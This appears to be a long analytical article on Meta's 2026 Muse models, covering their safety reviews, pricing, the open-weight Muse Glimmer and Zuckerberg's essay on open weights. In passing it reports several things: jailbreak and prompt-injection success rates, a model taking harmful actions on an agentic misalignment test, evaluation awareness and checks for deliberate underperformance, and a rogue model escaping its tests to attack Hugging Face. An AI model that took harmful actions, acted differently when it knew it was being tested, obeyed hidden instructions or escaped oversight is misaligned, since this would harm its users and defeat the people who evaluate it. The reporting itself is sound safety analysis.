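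The tricks were also fixed templates, which are easier to resist than an attacker who adapts. In a broader test of forbidden requests, an AI attacker that adjusted its approach over several messages got past Muse Spark's refusals 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. That test wasn't specific to weapons and ran on the model without Meta AI's extra layers, but it gives reason to doubt that the model's own refusals would stop a persistent person. Meta planned to add adaptive attacks to its weapons tests.

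### Cybersecurity

Meta rated the cyber risk moderate or lower because Muse Spark was not very good at hacking. It knew about as much as its rivals, scoring 89.8% on a multiple-choice test where they all scored around 90%, but it was worse at applying that knowledge. It solved 65.4% of the puzzles on its first attempt in Cybench, a set drawn from hacking competitions, while Anthropic reports 93% for Claude Opus 4.6.

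The clearest evidence came from tests of realistic attacks on networks of several machines. Meta reports that Muse Spark could solve 70% of isolated challenges but completed none of the ten full attacks, because it could not combine the steps. OpenAI reports that, in an earlier version of the same test, GPT-5.4 solved five of 11 scenarios at least once, but OpenAI does not say how many attempts that took.

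The model also refused nearly all of the most serious requests for help with cyberattacks, complying with only 0.2%. Attackers who used tricks succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 32% to 59% of the time against rival models. The drawback was that Meta AI often refused harmless requests. The model alone turned down 11% of harmless cybersecurity questions, but Meta AI's default mode, which adds other layers around the model, turned down 30.3%.

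Meta based the cyber rating only on what the model could do, without giving it credit for refusals. That makes the rating more relevant to an open release than the biological one, because a model that is weak at hacking stays weak when its safeguards are removed. The rating would not have been enough to approve an open release, because for open weights the framework also requires cyber tests on a model that testers have fine-tuned to bring out more of its ability.

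### Loss of control and test awareness

Meta also rated the risk of loss of control moderate or lower, again mainly because of the model's limited abilities. The model was too weak at long research projects to speed up AI development beyond Meta's ability to test new models. It also tended to do noticeably worse at an assigned task when pursuing a hidden goal alongside it, which would make it easier to catch.

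Muse Spark's behavior was less reassuring. It took harmful actions 47.7% of the time on Agentic Misalignment, which tests models working as autonomous agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 51.4% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example of an acceptable maximum for models that have reached certain levels of capability. Muse Spark would have narrowly passed, but Meta could already have known the score when it published that limit. Meta argued that the result did not yet matter much for the Meta AI app, where the model had little autonomy.

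The model did better on honesty. It told the truth under pressure 89.1% of the time on a test called MASK, above the framework's example minimum of 40%. It also behaved almost the same whether testers told it that it was in training or in use.

Good behavior in a test means less if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, that it had observed. Testers can see it when the model's written reasoning includes remarks about being tested. In Meta's own tests, such remarks appeared in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2% of samples from internal ones. The gap suggests that the model partly recognized public test material, perhaps from its training data, and was not just detecting that it was being tested.

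Meta then looked for signs that this awareness changed the model's behavior and found them in three of 20 evaluations. None of the three measured dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch, and they mostly involved outside tests whose materials were public. On the dangerous-capability tests, the model almost never mentioned being tested, and Meta found too little evidence to conclude that the model was deliberately underperforming.

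These results make it unlikely that Muse Spark hid major abilities from the weapons tests. They are weaker evidence about its character, since a model can recognize a test without writing that it has done so. Meta acknowledged that a sophisticated enough model could make a whole set of evaluations look credible, and that behavioral tests alone cannot rule this out. The launch-day post was less careful and said the evaluations "confirm" that the model lacked the autonomy to pose such risks.

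Doubts like these weigh more heavily against an open release, because Meta could not correct downloaded copies if the tests had missed something.

### Who made the decision

Meta names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as key decision-makers on the risk ratings. Wang, the Chief AI Officer, ran the laboratory that built the model and needed a successful launch. Under the framework, he also supervises the Director, and either can approve a deployment.

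Legal, policy and compliance teams also took part in the review, and Meta's board oversees compliance across the company. Outside firms helped design the weapons tests and interpret the results. But Meta disclosed no veto for any of these groups, so the final judgment belonged to an executive with a strong interest in the outcome.

Wang's conflict of interest matters most where the evidence left room for judgment, especially in the decision that the safeguards had reduced the risk from high to moderate. It does not prove that the ratings were wrong. A company that wanted to publish only good news would probably have left out the high rating for weapons risk and Apollo's finding.

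### Why the review could not clear the weights

The report's conclusion applies to Muse Spark as used inside Meta AI. Meta assumed that users would not have the weights, so it did not test the model with malicious fine-tuning, which its own framework requires it to consider before an open release. It made the same assumption about the weights again in June.

The refusal rates would not apply to an open version either, because Meta measured them on the finished product. They do not show how often the model alone would refuse a question about weapons, or how long its refusals would survive retraining. For the weapons tasks, Meta's testers used a version of Muse Spark that lacked most of its safety training, and they overcame its remaining refusals without retraining it or noticeably worsening its answers.

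If Meta had released the model openly, it would also have lost the ability to monitor and repair it. Before launch, a team of outside testers found a handful of ways around Muse Spark's refusals. Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI but could not have done so in downloaded copies.

Some testing was also incomplete because the first release was limited. Meta concentrated on weapons similar to known ones and postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help experts develop new biological weapons, saying a future deployment would trigger it. Meta expected the model's skill with biological design software to matter most when users could connect the model to that software, for example through an API, and developers who download a model can connect it to any software they choose.

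Ordinary developers would also have had a problem using Muse Spark as an agent. On one benchmark, instructions hidden in the material it read hijacked it in 11.7% of cases, compared with 3% or less for its three rivals. Meta called this a baseline for the future because Meta AI did not yet let the model act through users' outside accounts, but people who download weights often want to build agents that do.

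Meta had not done the work needed to determine whether an open version of Muse Spark would be unacceptably dangerous. It said it would publish additional reports if it released the model in a substantially different way. It carried out a separate review, under a newer framework, before releasing Muse Spark Open in October.

### Wang's explanation

In an interview in early June, Wang said Meta had reduced the biological risks before launching Muse Spark, but that the findings had helped inform the decision not to release the model as open source, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI chief sees opportunity in models’ giving health advice* (2026). He did not describe the concerns in detail.

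telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* quotes Wang as saying that the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly biological risk, though other risks were also elevated. The article claims that Meta could not safely contain these risks in an open release, and its headline presents Wang as admitting that the old open-source policy did not work. The quotation supports neither claim, because Wang said that tests had raised an alarm, not that they had shown no open version could be safe.

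The safety report supports his account. Once Meta had rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk, its framework did not allow it to publish the weights without showing that the safeguards could withstand retraining. Meta had no such evidence in April, so releasing the weights then would have broken the company's new rules.

But "helped inform" leaves room for other reasons, and many observers thought competition was the main one. Fortune (2025) had described the general argument the previous summer: rivals can copy an open model, fine-tune it, or turn the technology behind it into a commodity. Meta was also trying to catch up with its rivals. Wang gave his first interview about Muse Spark in May, and the hosts wrote in the introduction to Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026) that he had tried his best to convince them that Meta could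 catch up.

The timing fits both explanations. In December, the insiders who described a possible closed release talked about money, not weapons. But Wang said the alarm came early in training, so Meta may have known about the risk by then.

Meta's silence about the model's size and architecture is better evidence of a commercial motive. Safety can explain why Meta did not publish the weights in April, but not why it stopped publishing nearly everything else. Muse Spark's parameter count, for example, would not help anyone make a weapon, but it would help a competitor estimate what the model costs to run.

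## Image and video models and a paid API, July

Meta gained a stronger commercial reason to keep its models closed in July 2026, when it began charging developers to use them. On July 7, it launched an image generator, Muse Image, and previewed a video generator, Muse Video. On July 9, it released Muse Spark 1.1, an update to its April model, along with the Meta Model API, its first paid access for developers. It did not publish the weights of any of the three models.

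### What became of Mango

In December, the Wall Street Journal had described Mango as an image and video model due in the first half of 2026. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Mango was the original code name of Muse Image. Meta did not use the code name in its launch posts, so the link between the two names depends on CNBC's reporting.

The link between Mango and Muse Video is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because Meta built its image and video generators on the same pre-trained model and the Journal had said Mango would handle both. If the inference is right, Meta missed its target by a week for images and by longer for video.

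### How the generators work

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), Muse Image works more like an agent than like the many image generators that turn a prompt directly into a picture. It can search the web, write and run programs, and inspect its drafts before it answers.

One of Meta's examples is a drawing of a woman scanning a QR code on a conference poster. An image generator that draws the code directly may produce a convincing pattern that no phone can read. Muse Image writes a program to generate a real code, opens the file to check that it scans, and builds the scene around it. It then redraws the woman so that she looks at her phone.

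Meta says the model learned to check and correct its drafts during reinforcement learning, without being designed to, because corrected images were better and earned higher rewards. The model also improves with more computing power per request. In Meta's internal tests, each doubling added roughly the same number of points to its rating from human judges. Generating many images and keeping the best one soon stopped helping, while spending the same computing power on reasoning worked considerably better.

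Meta did not give the size or training data of either generator. On Arena, the voting site where Meta had entered a special version of Llama 4, Muse Image ranked second on July 5 both for creating images from text and for editing images. Muse Video, which also produces sound, ranked third for creating video from text. Meta acknowledged that Muse Video still had trouble matching sound to picture and making fast movement physically realistic.

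### Who could use them

| | Muse Image | Muse Video | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Images | Video with sound | Text |
| Consumers in July | Free in Meta AI, with more use for subscribers | "Coming soon" | Free in Meta AI's Thinking mode |
| Outside developers in July | No access | No access | Paid API |
| Weights | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Muse Image was also available in Instagram Stories in the United States and on WhatsApp in some countries. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) said advertisers would get it within weeks through Advantage+, Meta's tool for making and placing ads. Axios' *Meta's AI catch-up effort gets a new look* (2026) reported that at launch, Meta was still deciding whether to offer it to outside developers. Meta later added it to the paid API, according to its developer site.

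Muse Image let users tag any public Instagram account and use that person's photos in a new picture. Axios reported that Meta had turned the feature on by default, so people had to opt out. Many Instagram users were outraged, and Meta removed the feature on July 10, after three days, saying it had "missed the mark". Because Meta hosted the model and controlled access to the photos, it could withdraw the feature for everyone at once.

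Meta has not released the weights of either generator since. It later opened two Muse models for other purposes. Muse Glimmer takes in video but does not generate it, and Meta describes Muse Spark Open as a model for programming. An open image generator would weaken one of Meta's protections. Images from Meta AI carry an invisible watermark, Content Seal, which Meta says survives cropping and screenshots. If the software around the model adds the watermark, someone running the weights can skip that step.

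### Muse Spark 1.1

The April model was weak at programming and long tasks. Axios' *Meta updates its Spark model, releases developer version* (2026) quotes Wang calling these "priority areas" for the update. The new version accepts about a million tokens at a time, four times as many as before. Long jobs can still fill that limit, so Meta trained the model to condense its record of the work while keeping the steps it will need later. The model can also work as a subagent for another model, handing back decisions it lacks the authority to make.

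Meta also improved Muse Spark 1.1's computer use, the ability to operate ordinary programs through the screen as a person would. Working one click at a time is slow. According to Meta's announcement, the model learned to write a short script where that is faster, click where that is simpler, and send several actions together. In one demonstration, it picks usable photos from a phone video of an item for sale and creates a Facebook Marketplace listing in the user's browser.

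*Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects results from outside leaderboards.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.1 | Selected rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 51 | Claude Sonnet 5: 53; GPT-5.6 Luna: 51 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 71.3 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 71.4; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 70.1 |
| MCP Atlas (using software tools over several steps) | 88.1% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 83.6%; Claude Fable 5: 83.3% |
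| JobBench (professional tasks) | 54.7% | Claude Fable 5: 57.4%; Claude Opus 4.8: 48.4% |

The April model had scored 43 on the updated Intelligence Index, so Meta gained eight points in three months and closed about half of its gap with the leader. The tool-use result is the most impressive in the table, but it comes from a leaderboard run by Scale AI, the company Wang founded and Meta half owns. The score may be accurate, but a similar result from a tester with no ties to Meta would be more convincing.

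Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, pointed out that Meta compared the model with older versions of its rivals' products and did not say how it measured up against OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest ones. Osmani wanted Meta to publish its benchmark methods. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* does include a chapter on them, with appendices on test settings and sample sizes.

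Meta announced that Muse Spark 1.1 was "within safe margins" in all three risk areas of its safety framework. The April model had needed safeguards to reduce its weapons risk to an acceptable level. The announcement did not include a rating for Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards, which is the rating that matters most for an open release.

### What the API costs

Meta charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Cached input, which is text the system has kept from an earlier request, costs 15 cents per million. This discount matters for agents, which repeatedly send the same files and instructions.

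Running a programming agent that reads 10 million tokens, 8 million of them cached, and writes 1 million would cost $7.95 with Muse Spark 1.1: $2.50 for the new input, $1.20 for the cached input and $4.25 for the output. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the output alone would cost $25, more than three times the Muse Spark total.

That calculation assumes both models use the same number of tokens, but one may need far more than the other to finish the same job. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by measuring the cost of completing its test tasks. Muse Spark 1.1 averaged 26 cents per task on the Intelligence Index, much less than the most expensive models. Among models that matched or beat its score, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost less, averaging 21 cents.

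At first, only developers in the United States could use the API, and they had to join a waitlist. Each received $20 of credit, enough for about 4.7 million output tokens. By the end of July, American developers could also use the model through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies.

In September, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported strong demand for a "contributor tier" that makes Meta's coding product much cheaper for developers who let the company use their work.

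### High margins or a subsidy?

Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that some other laboratories' pricing was "very extreme and has very high margins", and that Meta could offer frontier or very high-level intelligence at a much lower price. Siegler argues in *Your AI Margin is Meta's Opportunity* that Meta can charge less because advertising pays for its AI. OpenAI has no comparable business and depends on raising enormous sums from investors. Martin Peers of The Information likewise thought Meta intended to "spend a fortune" subsidizing its model to take customers from its rivals.

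Neither side had the numbers to prove its case. A high price can reflect either a high margin or a large model that is expensive to run. A laboratory can make a good profit on every token it sells and still lose money, because it has to pay for research and training the next model. GPT-5.6 Luna counts against Zuckerberg's argument, because at least one of the companies he criticized could match Meta's prices at the same level of performance. It is also a reason to doubt that Meta must be selling at a loss. Outsiders cannot easily estimate what Muse Spark 1.1 costs to run without knowing its size.

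Meta could afford to keep its API prices low for a while, since it held $90.3 billion in cash and securities. In the second quarter, advertising brought in $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion in revenue, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). But Meta was spending nearly everything it earned. Its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for data centers and equipment, was $784 million for the quarter, down 91% (Ortutay, *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%*, 2026). Susan Li, its chief financial officer, presented the API to investors as a source of revenue that would help pay for building the data centers.

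### How selling access changes the case for openness

Once Meta started selling access to its models, Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that giving Llama away cost the company little no longer held. He told Bloomberg that because Muse Spark 1.1 was not open source, Meta was building its first "real serious API."

If Meta published the weights, other companies could host the model and sell access to it without having paid to train it, unless the license prohibited this. Competition would push the price toward the cost of computing, so Meta could still sell access but couldn't charge much for the model itself.

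When an analyst asked about open models on the July 29 earnings call, Zuckerberg denied that there was a conflict. He said that someone still has to run an open model, and that a company that has plenty of computing power and can run the model efficiently will keep an advantage. He is right that most developers would rather rent a large model than buy the machines for it. But earlier in the call, he had said he expected a "significantly higher margin on selling intelligence rather than selling compute directly", and hosting a model that anyone else can host is much closer to selling compute.

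The conflict is small as long as Meta earns little from each token. It would grow if Meta planned to win customers with low prices and then raise prices, because with open weights those customers could move to a cheaper host. Meta would also learn less about how people use the model, since those who run it on their own machines send Meta no usage data. Zuckerberg told investors that products improve as a company learns from its users.

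API sales were too new to appear in Meta's second-quarter results. The hope of future API income gave Meta a reason to keep its strongest models closed, but much less reason to withhold a small or older one.

### What Meta said about future open versions

On July 7, Axios reported that Meta still planned to release an open model based on Spark but had not done so. Two days later, Meta announced Muse Spark 1.1 but did not repeat its April statement that it hoped to open future versions.

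In a July 28 Wall Street Journal op-ed, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), Zuckerberg asked whether superintelligence would be "restricted to a few institutions" or empower everyone. The question did not commit Meta to releasing weights, because the company could claim to empower everyone with a free chatbot.

He was more specific on the earnings call the next day. He said Meta expected to "get back to releasing some open source models at some point soon" and would offer both open and closed models. He did not specify a date, license or model. He also said Meta had always planned to offer both, which is hard to reconcile with his remarks to Patel in April 2025 about open-sourcing what Meta builds.

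Zuckerberg also gave investors a new explanation for the closed releases. Wang had cited biological risk in June, but Zuckerberg said that open models take more work. He said a model that serves only Meta's own products can be uneven, while one that outsiders will use for many purposes has to be more "well-rounded", and he had not wanted to hold the new laboratory back. This reasonably explains why the April model was closed, since it ran mainly in Meta's apps. It does not explain why Muse Spark 1.1 was closed, because Meta was already selling that model to outside developers for whatever they wanted to build.

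On the same call, Zuckerberg rejected the idea of replacing Meta's own frontier models with other companies' open ones. He said those models were weaker than frontier models and that Meta could not count on other companies to keep releasing them. Developers who had built on Llama had the same worry about Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that within two weeks of the call, Meta announced a plan to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

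## Muse Glimmer and the promise to open Muse Spark 1.2, August and September

Muse Spark 1.2 came out on August 5, a week after the earnings call, with closed weights like the versions before it. On August 10, Meta said it would open the weights of a version of Spark 1.2 within weeks. The same day, it released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model and the company's first open-weight language model since Llama 4. Zuckerberg also published a 6,500-word essay arguing that powerful AI is safer when everyone has it.

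### Muse Spark 1.2

Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 mainly for programming, alongside Muse Code, a coding agent that developers run from a command line. *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that Meta measured a rise from 76.2% to 82.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. *Muse Spark 1.2* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a smaller gain on the same benchmark, from 78% to 80%. The model improved more at office work, gaining 260 points on the second version of GDPval-AA to reach 1631, the fifth-best rating at the time.

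Muse Spark 1.2 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, three points above version 1.1 and seven below the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 57. So even if Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 unchanged, developers could already get a stronger open-weight model from a Chinese company, though probably not from an American one.

The model also declined more questions it could not answer. On Artificial Analysis' factual test, it attempted 67% of the questions, down from 95% for the April version. Its accuracy fell to 38%, but it invented answers less often.

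Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would open the weights of "a version" of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". As in April, that wording left Meta free to publish a smaller or altered model. Axios also called this model and Muse Glimmer the largest American open-source models. The claim is wrong about Glimmer, which has about a quarter as many parameters as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Outsiders could not check the claim for Muse Spark 1.2 because Meta kept the size of its Spark models secret.

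### How Meta built Muse Glimmer

Meta designed Glimmer to fit in 32 gigabytes of graphics memory, which it considers the practical limit for consumer hardware. The model has 29.6 billion parameters, including 1.8 billion in an image encoder. It can take images as input but outputs only text.

Glimmer is dense, although Meta had switched to mixture-of-experts models with Llama 4. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's technical report, attributes the choice to the memory limit, since a mixture-of-experts model has to keep every expert loaded. Meta trained a series of small models of each kind and extrapolated from their results to final models that would fit in the same memory. The dense design needed 40 to 50% as much training compute as the mixture of experts to reach the same quality. The result holds for a fixed memory limit and Meta's training budget, so it doesn't show that Meta was wrong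 to use experts in models that run in data centers.

A model also needs memory for its record of the conversation so far, called the key-value cache, which can grow to many gigabytes during a long job. Glimmer has 52 layers, and in every group of four, three cover only the last 2,048 tokens and the fourth covers the whole context. Each layer stores 1,024 bytes per token, so for a context of 131,072 tokens, the 13 full-range layers need about 1.7 gigabytes and the other 39 together need less than 0.1. If every layer covered the whole context, the cache would take up about 7 gigabytes.

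Meta trained Glimmer by distillation from Muse Spark. Normally a model learns from the single token that came next in a text. While pre-training Muse Spark, Meta saved the model's scores for its 256 most likely next tokens, and Glimmer learned to match them. If Muse Spark gives a token probability *p* and Glimmer gives it *q*, training reduces the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over the candidates, which is zero when the two models agree. This teaches Glimmer which other tokens would have been reasonable, as well as which one appeared. For the last 5% of pre-training, Meta went back to the actual next tokens, because the saved scores leave out every token below the top 256.

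Meta also used Muse Spark in the later stages of training. Glimmer was first trained on Muse Spark's worked examples of reasoning and tool use. Muse Spark then rated Glimmer's own attempts token by token, to train it to recover from its mistakes. Reinforcement learning followed. To train Glimmer as an assistant, Meta generated fictional people, each with 10 to 14 contacts and weeks of email, messages and calendar entries, and had AI agents carry out tasks for them in imitation apps.

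The technical report, dated October 26, gives far more detail about training than Meta had published for any Muse Spark model up to August. But Meta did not release the training code or data. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, describes the data in one sentence, as public material, data from third parties, and information from Meta's own products and services. Glimmer therefore has open weights and an open-source license but does not meet the strict definition of an open-source model.

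Muse Glimmer uses the Apache 2.0 license, as Gemma 4 does. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) called it a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". By releasing a small distilled model on permissive terms, Meta copied Google's approach with Gemma.

### What runs it

At two bytes per parameter, Glimmer's language model takes up 55.7 gigabytes. Meta released two compressed versions as well.

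| | Full precision | Larger compressed version | Smaller compressed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the language model | 55.7 GB | 19.7 GB | 16.8 GB |
| Graphics memory Meta has in mind | 64 GB | 32 GB | 24 GB |
| Average accuracy on 15 benchmarks | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.8% |

Meta describes the compression as roughly four bits per weight, but the larger version averages between five and six. The average is higher because Meta searched for the parts of the network that compression degrades most and kept them more precise, which helps explain why this version loses almost no quality.

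Meta also released a small "drafter" model that predicts up to 15 tokens ahead. Glimmer checks the predictions all at once and keeps the correct ones, which is faster than producing each token in turn and does not change the quality of the output. This raised the average speed from 75 to 233 tokens per second on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, and from 24 to 38 on a Mac with an M4 Max chip.

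Changing the model takes more hardware than running it. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) says that one 80-gigabyte data center chip is enough to train a small add-on to the model, while retraining all the weights takes eight.

Willison had complained in April that Meta no longer made models for laptops, but Glimmer was small enough to run on one. He ran an 18-gigabyte version on his own machine, where it used tools to explore a software project and described a photograph of pelicans in detail. When he asked it to draw a pelican, the parts came out "pretty jumbled together". He liked the size because a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory would still have room for other programs.

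### Scores

Meta compared Glimmer with Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 at similar sizes. These are Meta's figures.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas (using software tools) | 75.5% | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| DeepSearchQA (online research) | 74.6% | 61.7% | 71.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 51.2% | 36.9% | 50.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 76.0% | 66.6% | 77.2% |
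| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 51.7% | 43.4% | 60.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 65.9% | 58.5% | 75.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 83.5% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| GDPval-AA (office work, rating) | 953 | 811 | 1141 |

Of the 22 tests of ability on the model card, Glimmer came first on 12, Qwen on eight and Gemma on two. Meta's claim that Glimmer sets "a new standard" for its size is fair when Glimmer is compared with Gemma, which it beat on 19 tests, but too strong when it is compared with Qwen. Glimmer's largest lead over Qwen was on MCP Atlas, the test run by Scale AI, which Meta half owns. Qwen was clearly better at command-line work and at operating a computer, both of which matter for an agent on someone's own machine.

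Glimmer was also far behind Muse Spark 1.2, the model Meta was selling, trailing it by 678 points on GDPval-AA. Under the usual formula for chess-style ratings, Glimmer would win about one in 50 comparisons between the two. Developers who wanted to run something close to Meta's best model had to wait for the promised weights.

### Safety documentation

Meta's safety framework did not require a full review of Glimmer, because the model is generally weaker than Muse Spark and so does not count as "Frontier AI". Meta assessed it anyway and rated it moderate or lower in all three risk areas. It based the chemical and biological rating on tests of Glimmer itself, and inferred the cybersecurity and loss of control ratings from those of the April Muse Spark.

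On a test of practical virology, Glimmer scored 37.0%, below Gemma's 43.5% and the 49.7% that Meta had reported for Muse Spark in April. It trailed Kimi K3 on all six scientific benchmarks, though only narrowly on a test about laboratory procedures (80.2% against 81.9%). Meta concluded that Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats", partly by comparing it with what people could already download. Muse Spark had received a high rating despite the same comparison. But Meta also ran the tasks based on the steps that normally stop real attackers, and those gave a moderate or lower rating too.

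The model card reports no malicious fine-tuning tests. The inferred ratings have the same gap because Meta had not tried malicious fine-tuning on Muse Spark either. The omission probably matters little for a model this size, but it would matter much more for Muse Spark 1.2.

The more immediate risk is that Glimmer will mishandle its owner's affairs. Meta trained it to share only the information a task requires, rewarding it for passing that information on and penalizing it for sharing more. Meta also trained it to ignore instructions hidden in emails and web pages.

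| | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate sharing of private information | 26.4% | 12.1% | 53.4% |
| Necessary information shared | 64.8% | 53.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden instructions succeed (five tries) | 28.4% | 25.6% | 40.3% |

Glimmer was much safer than Qwen on both counts. It was somewhat less safe than Gemma but more useful. An attack success rate of 28% is still high for software that can read a person's mail and send replies. Meta recommends adding guardrails, such as asking the user before any action that cannot be undone, but whoever installs the model has to build them.

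### Zuckerberg's argument

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, however carefully its makers aligned it, because people want different things and it would have to put some people's values above others'. He proposes relying instead on people and institutions with competing interests to keep one another in check.

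He argues, for example, that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Likewise, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix the weaknesses first. He therefore considers concentration the greatest danger, and singles out laboratories that train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

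This is mainly an argument for wide access, like Wang's case in April, and a free assistant would provide much of that access. Open weights matter more if the goal is to limit the power of AI companies. But Zuckerberg committed Meta only to releasing "some open source models soon".

His requests to the government went further:

- Loosen the restrictions on training data that, he says, put American laboratories at a disadvantage to foreign ones.
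- Protect distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".
- Leave people free to use foreign open models, and compete by making American ones better.
- Keep the export controls on chips, which he credits with slowing foreign laboratories.
- Avoid rules that delay American releases, "even by a month". Laboratories would instead give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that it could repair critical systems early.

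Meta is hurrying because of competition from China. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Chinese companies led in open-weight models, with Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash rivaling top American systems. Zuckerberg wrote that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable".

The request about distillation put Meta at odds with its rivals. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation by Chinese laboratories. Meta had its own interest in the practice. Bloomberg's sources had said in December that Wang's team was distilling from other companies' models. Protecting distillation would also let others distill from Muse Spark, but a company that is catching up gains more from such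 a rule than the companies ahead of it do.

### A change from 2025

The essay is less cautious than Zuckerberg's July 2025 memo. Fortune reported that he warned in the memo that AI could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". He repeated the worry about replacement in 2026, but told Axios that centralization worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

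He was partly returning to his 2024 argument for Llama, that institutions with more computing power can hold off attackers with less. The new essay extends that idea from hackers to businesses, governments and AI systems themselves. Meta's practice changed less than his emphasis, because the company still decided what to open release by release, as the 2025 memo had said it would.

His treatment of biological risk is the hardest part to reconcile with open weights. He calls for humility, notes that biological attacks have been rare, and says that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", society should adjust. Adjusting then would be too late for weights that people had already downloaded. Two months earlier, Wang had cited biological risk as a reason for keeping the April model closed.

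### Does wide access arm attackers?

*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions, which critics could cite as an example. Axios later explained that a contractor had given Meta's model internet access during testing. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked why Meta thought people could control something far smarter than themselves, and called for a pause on advanced AI.

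Zuckerberg replies that police, armies and security teams will have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. He also cites Hugging Face, which used an open model to help fight off an intrusion by a rogue OpenAI model. According to Reuters, Hugging Face chose a Chinese open-weight model because closed ones restrict cybersecurity work. The case is good evidence that restrictions can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence about attackers, because the intruder was a closed model that had escaped from OpenAI's own tests.

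The reply also changes the argument, because if safety depends on defenders having more power than everyone else, it does not come from equal access, and someone has to decide who the defenders are. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, also of the Future of Life Institute, had made this point to Time about the 2024 version, saying "not all 'large actors' are benevolent".

Extra computing power helps defenders most in cybersecurity, where they can find a flaw and patch it. Protecting a population against a new disease takes much longer. Zuckerberg's answer is to control the physical materials and speed up the approval of treatments. Those measures are sensible, but governments would need them in place before Meta released the weights.

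Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, makes the same point. It complains that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle an engineered pandemic or another harm that leaves no chance to learn from mistakes. It also objects that he treats safety as a question of who has AI, when labs already struggle to control their models in tests. Some people at Meta shared the concern. Dawn Song, its vice president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 employees of AI companies who had signed a July statement asking the government for a way to slow development.

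Zuckerberg discusses loss of control, conceding that a self-improving AI system might turn a fraction of the world's computing power into more intelligence than everyone else has combined, which would destroy the balance. He proposes that Meta and other large companies build enough data centers that most computing still serves people's goals. Everyone else's safety would then depend on how a few companies allocate their computing power.

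### Would Meta hold the power?

Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI matters, partly because people need it to defend voting and benefits systems. But he told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's AI, even if all of it were open. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly argued that control by an elite and distribution by Meta are not the only options, since governments could also require independent audits or make companies liable for harm.

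Platformer found that the policy requests "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". They do, which is a reason to check the arguments carefully but does not refute them. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and no mention of advertising, Meta's main business. The omission is striking because the essay is about an agent that would understand "everything you care about".

Zuckerberg anticipated some of this. He wants several leading laboratories with different values, agents that follow their users' goals instead of Meta's, and a private mode in which even Meta could not see a person's information. He also promised Meta's board a role in approving releases. These measures would limit what Meta knows and what it could do unnoticed, but Meta would still own the model and could change its terms. Open weights are his best answer to the objection, because they let people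 keep using a model without Meta. In August, Glimmer was the only Muse model with open weights.

### Muse Spark 1.3

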